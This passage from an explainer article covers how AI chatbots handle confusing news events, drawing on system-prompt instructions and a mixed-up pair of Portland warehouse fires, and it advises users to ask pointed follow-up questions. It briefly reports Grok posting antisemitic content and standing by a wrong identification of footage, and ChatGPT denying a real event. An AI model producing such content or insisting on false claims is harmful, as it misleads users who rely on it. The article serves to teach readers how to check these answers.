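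Looking for several viewpoints can help when two sides dispute who started a battle, but it doesn't help Grok tell the Portland fires apart, because the people posting about them don't disagree. The instruction to distrust the media could make confusion worse if it led Grok to prefer a short post to a news report that names the state. But that instruction covers only subjective viewpoints, and nobody has shown that it caused errors of this kind.

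For fast-moving events, an unofficial copy of the prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), encourages wide searches on X and tells Grok to search carefully "over chronological events to construct a comprehensive final answer". If the copy is accurate, this instruction could encourage the Portland error, because the four posts look like one fire with a rising number of injuries when read in chronological order.

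Even officially published prompts may not match the ones in use. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed an instruction that Willison couldn't find in the history of its published prompts. He noted that the company updated the public copies by hand.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of Claude's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Claude about an instruction missing from the published text, Claude described additional blocks, including guidelines for web search and citations. Those unpublished guidelines are the most likely to cover conflicting sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that the company designs Claude to point out when claims are disputed or sources may conflict.

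The published part does include advice on one recent event. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, then restored it on 1 July. The prompt Willison quotes summarises these events and tells Claude not to deny them, and to look for newer information when it can search, because things may have changed. This guards against denials like ChatGPT's about the capture of Maduro, but it doesn't address confusion between two events.

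### What users can do

A user can ask the assistant to check its own answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually improve if they take a "second whack" at a question. He suggests asking them to look at the evidence and sources and then summarise them. His advice comes from experience, and NPR's test didn't measure its effect.

Grok withdrew its Cyclone Alfred claim when a user asked it to look again, but it stood by its wrong identification of the Minab footage.

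A general request to check the sources might not correct the Portland answer, for the same reason that a citation check can miss the error. More specific questions are more likely to expose the mistake:

- "Which source gives the number eleven, and does it name the state?" A correct reply would have to admit that P4 doesn't.
- "Was there another warehouse fire in a different Portland this weekend?" This could prompt a new search that finds P3.
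- "When did each source report its number, and when did that fire start?" This could separate an update from a new event.

Including the state and date in the first question also helps, as does leaving out details the user isn't sure of. Asking "Why did injuries in Oregon rise to eleven?" can lead the assistant to explain an increase that never happened. Suzgun and colleagues found that models often accept such false premises.

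Users should open the source for anything important. NPR cites a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Users need to find the state as well as the number. If the post doesn't give the state, they can look for a local news report or a statement from the fire department.
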